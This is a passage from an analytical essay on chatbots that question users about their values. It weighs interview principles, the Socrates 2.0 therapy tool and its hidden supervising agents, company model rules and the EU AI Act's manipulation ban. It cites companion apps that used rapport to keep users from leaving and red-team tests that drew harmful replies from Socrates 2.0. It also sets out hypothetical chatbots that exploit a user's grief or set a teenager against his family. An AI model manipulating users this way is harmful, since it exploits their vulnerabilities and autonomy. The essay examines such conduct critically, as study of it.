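The Méndez Principles also depend on safeguards that most chatbots have no equivalent for. A suspect can stay silent, ask for a lawyer and complain to an independent body afterwards, and the officers have to keep a proper record. The Principles treat every interviewee as vulnerable and require extra care with those who are especially vulnerable, such as children. A chatbot automatically keeps a complete record, but the company that wrote the questions owns that record. Rapport isn't always a safeguard either, since the companion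 apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested had plenty of rapport with users and used it to stop them from leaving.

The principles are meant for officials, including administrative authorities, who are gathering information for an investigation. They would probably cover a welfare office that used a chatbot to question someone about suspected fraud. The same office would not breach the principles by requiring an ordinary applicant to explain what she owes to the taxpayers, because it isn't investigating her. The principles aren't a treaty, and they bind officials only where a country has put them into its own rules.

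### Socrates 2.0 and its hidden colleagues

A team at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago has tried to build some professional oversight into a chatbot. *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)* (Held, Pridgen and colleagues, 2024) describes the chatbot, which helps people examine distressing beliefs between therapy sessions. It takes the place of worksheets that many patients never fill in. The user chooses the belief. An assault victim might enter "If I had dressed differently, I would not have been assaulted", and the chatbot would ask what supports that belief and what else might be true.

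The first version of the chatbot talked too much, repeated itself and didn't end conversations when it should have. Held and colleagues therefore added two more AI agents, which the user can't see. One supervises the chatbot by reading the conversation and sending suggestions, much as a senior therapist might advise a trainee through an earpiece. The other estimates how strongly the user still holds the belief, so that the chatbot can try a different kind of question if the belief isn't changing, or end the conversation if it has changed enough.

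Held and colleagues tried to provoke harmful replies in more than 500 scenarios and succeeded in under 1% of cases. The supervising software then usually got the conversation back on course within three or four exchanges, but three more bad replies could matter a great deal to an assault victim. The supervisor takes nearly eight seconds to respond, while the chatbot takes about two and replies without waiting for it.

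Most of the human safeguards are not yet in place. The team intends the tool for patients who also see a therapist, but its first study tests the tool on its own, with 100 users and 50 clinicians. The researchers tell participants that nobody is monitoring the conversations and keep crisis numbers on the screen. By September 2024 they had recruited 55 people and had no results to report, so the evidence in the tool's favour was that five of six clinicians at their own centre would consider using it and that six people who had had mental health problems liked it, one of whom said it felt non-judgmental.

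Socrates 2.0 fails Padesky's standard because it tries to change the user's mind. Held and colleagues describe Socratic dialogue as a way of "identifying and dismantling" unhelpful beliefs, and their rating agent measures progress by how much the belief has weakened. This still seems acceptable, because the user has named a belief she wants to explore or be rid of and knows what the tool is for. But if a recipe chatbot used a hidden agent to estimate how comfortable the woman was with eating lamb, and changed its questions until she was less comfortable, she would have good reason to feel experimented on.

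### What the companies tell their chatbots

The large AI companies publish rules for how their general-purpose chatbots should behave. *Claude's constitution*, written by Askell and Carlsmith and released by Anthropic in January 2026, sets out the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude mustn't exploit psychological weaknesses. The document also gives a rule of thumb: if Claude is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. A question phrased to make the cook doubt herself would fail that test, because telling her about the phrasing would spoil the effect.

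Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to offer balanced perspectives, encourage people to think independently, and respect their right to reach their own conclusions, but they consider it a fault to moralise when nobody asked. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn programming. By the same reasoning, someone who asks for a roast lamb recipe should normally get one.

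Businesses that build products on Claude can adapt its behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't let them use it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example with false urgency or emotional exploitation. The company behind the recipe chatbot might argue that eating less meat is in the woman's interest. Whether Claude would go along with a hidden campaign of polite questions probably depends on how much the company told it.

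OpenAI calls its rules for its models the Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, it told them not to try to change anyone's mind. In February 2025 it replaced that instruction with one to seek the truth together with the user, which lets a model disagree with someone who believes the earth is flat. The 2025 versions forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by hiding relevant facts. This comes close to prohibiting what Breakey calls rational manipulation. It would also prohibit a chatbot from questioning only meat eaters, if the model had decided to do so by itself.

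In the same versions, OpenAI warns its models against paternalistic or moralising behaviour, and gives the example of suggesting that a user eat a vegetarian diet. The woman might understandably take a question about what she owes to animals as such a suggestion, although it isn't quite one. OpenAI does want the model to mention, briefly and respectfully, when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's own long-term goals, and then to accept the user's decision. If the woman had said that she was trying to give up meat, ChatGPT could remind her of that once before telling her how long to roast the joint.

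OpenAI goes further for personal decisions. In August 2025 it announced that when somebody asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help the person think the decision through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. This is almost exactly what Miller recommends for a counsellor in equipoise, and it is a sensible default for a chatbot that has only one person's account of the situation.

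But Miller treats equipoise as a choice the counsellor makes for each client, while OpenAI's announcement reads more like a general policy. If the boyfriend is violent, the imaginary waitress would expect the counsellor to have an opinion. A chatbot that answers only with questions should at least explain that it is staying neutral and why, as Miller and Rollnick would.

Study modes are the clearest case of companies leaving the choice to the user. When OpenAI introduced study mode in July 2025, students could turn it on or off at any point in a conversation, and parents and schools could not lock it on. Anthropic and Google also made their versions optional. Teachers complained, reasonably, that a student who wants the answer can get it with one click. Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey suggests that such students may learn less. A school could have good grounds for locking the mode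 during a lesson, since it is already allowed to require exercises, but those grounds don't apply to an adult who wants help with an everyday task such as cooking.

The company can rewrite any of these rules whenever it likes. Training a model to follow them doesn't guarantee that it will, and a user who thinks a chatbot has broken them can do little more than complain or leave.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

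Laws are harder to rewrite, and the European Union has one that seems designed to limit such questioning. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies only if a system meets all of several conditions, which the table applies to three chatbots. The first asks its plain question below the recipe. The second works for a seller of meat substitutes and uses its record of the woman's grief for her dog to choose when to ask. The third is a companion that asks a lonely teenager every night whether anyone in his family has ever really listened to him, until he stops speaking to them.

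| Condition | Plain question | Question timed to grief | Nightly questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody sells, supplies or uses the system in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No | Probably | Probably |
| It distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | No | Possibly | Probably |
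| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | No | Probably not | Quite possibly |

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission would apply it. The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Messages that use information a system has about one person's weaknesses to exploit them can count as manipulative techniques. So can techniques a system learned in training without anybody intending it. A company whose chatbot learned to guilt-trip users by trying thousands of questions therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody chose that technique.

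The condition about behaviour is harder to meet. The person must make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and her ability to decide must be appreciably impaired. If the chatbot's questions make her think less of herself but she still cooks lamb as before, it has influenced her beliefs and feelings without clearly meeting this condition. Most of the experiments on political opinions measured changes of this kind.

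The requirement of significant harm excludes nearly everything else. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the victims are. A woman who buys a nut roast because of a well-timed question loses a little money and a family tradition, which falls short of significant harm. In one of the Commission's own examples, even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban. The discomfort of quitting is temporary, and the benefit to their health outweighs it.

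Lara and Rodríguez-López treated subliminal messages about brushing one's teeth as obvious manipulation. They and the Commission needn't disagree, since the Commission is deciding only whether the chatbot is illegal under Article 5(1)(a). That ban protects people from harm, not from manipulation as such. A company that secretly steered its users towards a healthier diet would wrong them by the standards of most philosophers who write about manipulation, but it probably wouldn't violate the article.

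A neighbouring provision, Article 5(1)(b), bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It may not protect the welfare applicant who has to answer the chatbot's question before she can apply, because it also requires that the distorted behaviour cause significant harm or be likely to. She would suffer if she refused to answer, but if she gives in, she gets her food and the ban may not apply. The law that entitles her to apply is likely to protect her better.

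According to the AI Act's preamble, its bans shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, such as the patient's explicit consent. That would help a tool like Socrates 2.0 if a clinic in Europe prescribed it, but a wellness app that asked the same questions without a clinician couldn't count on it.

### Freedom of thought

Human rights law protects a person's thoughts whether or not interfering with them causes harm. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may limit how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but nothing can justify interfering with the freedom to hold a belief.

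Lawyers have written much more about religion under this article than about thought. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought has four parts: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means, and governments should provide conditions in which people can think freely.

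The freedom not to reveal one's thoughts bears most directly on a questioning chatbot, because every question about a user's values asks her to reveal them. A question she can skip doesn't infringe that freedom. The welfare office's questioning is much harder to defend, since the office belongs to the state and won't help the applicant until she discloses what she believes. The same is true of a state school that demands the boy's convictions about meat before it accepts his coursework. He could make up an answer, but that would be a poor defence of the school's demand.

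It is harder to say when a question alters someone's thoughts by impermissible means, since people alter each other's thoughts all day. Shaheed discusses several factors that might distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence, including whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, and how unequal the two sides were in power. A chatbot that kept a record of the woman's grief and used it without telling her would do badly on all three. The chatbot she asked that morning to challenge her does well on the first two, though the company still knows far more about her than she knows about it.

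She would find it hard to win a case on this basis, for two reasons. The covenant binds governments, so she would have to argue that hers had failed to protect her from a private company. The right is also absolute, so a court that found a violation couldn't excuse it, however good the company's purpose. Judges who take that seriously will probably apply the right only in extreme cases, such as forced indoctrination. Shaheed's report is advice and doesn't bind them.
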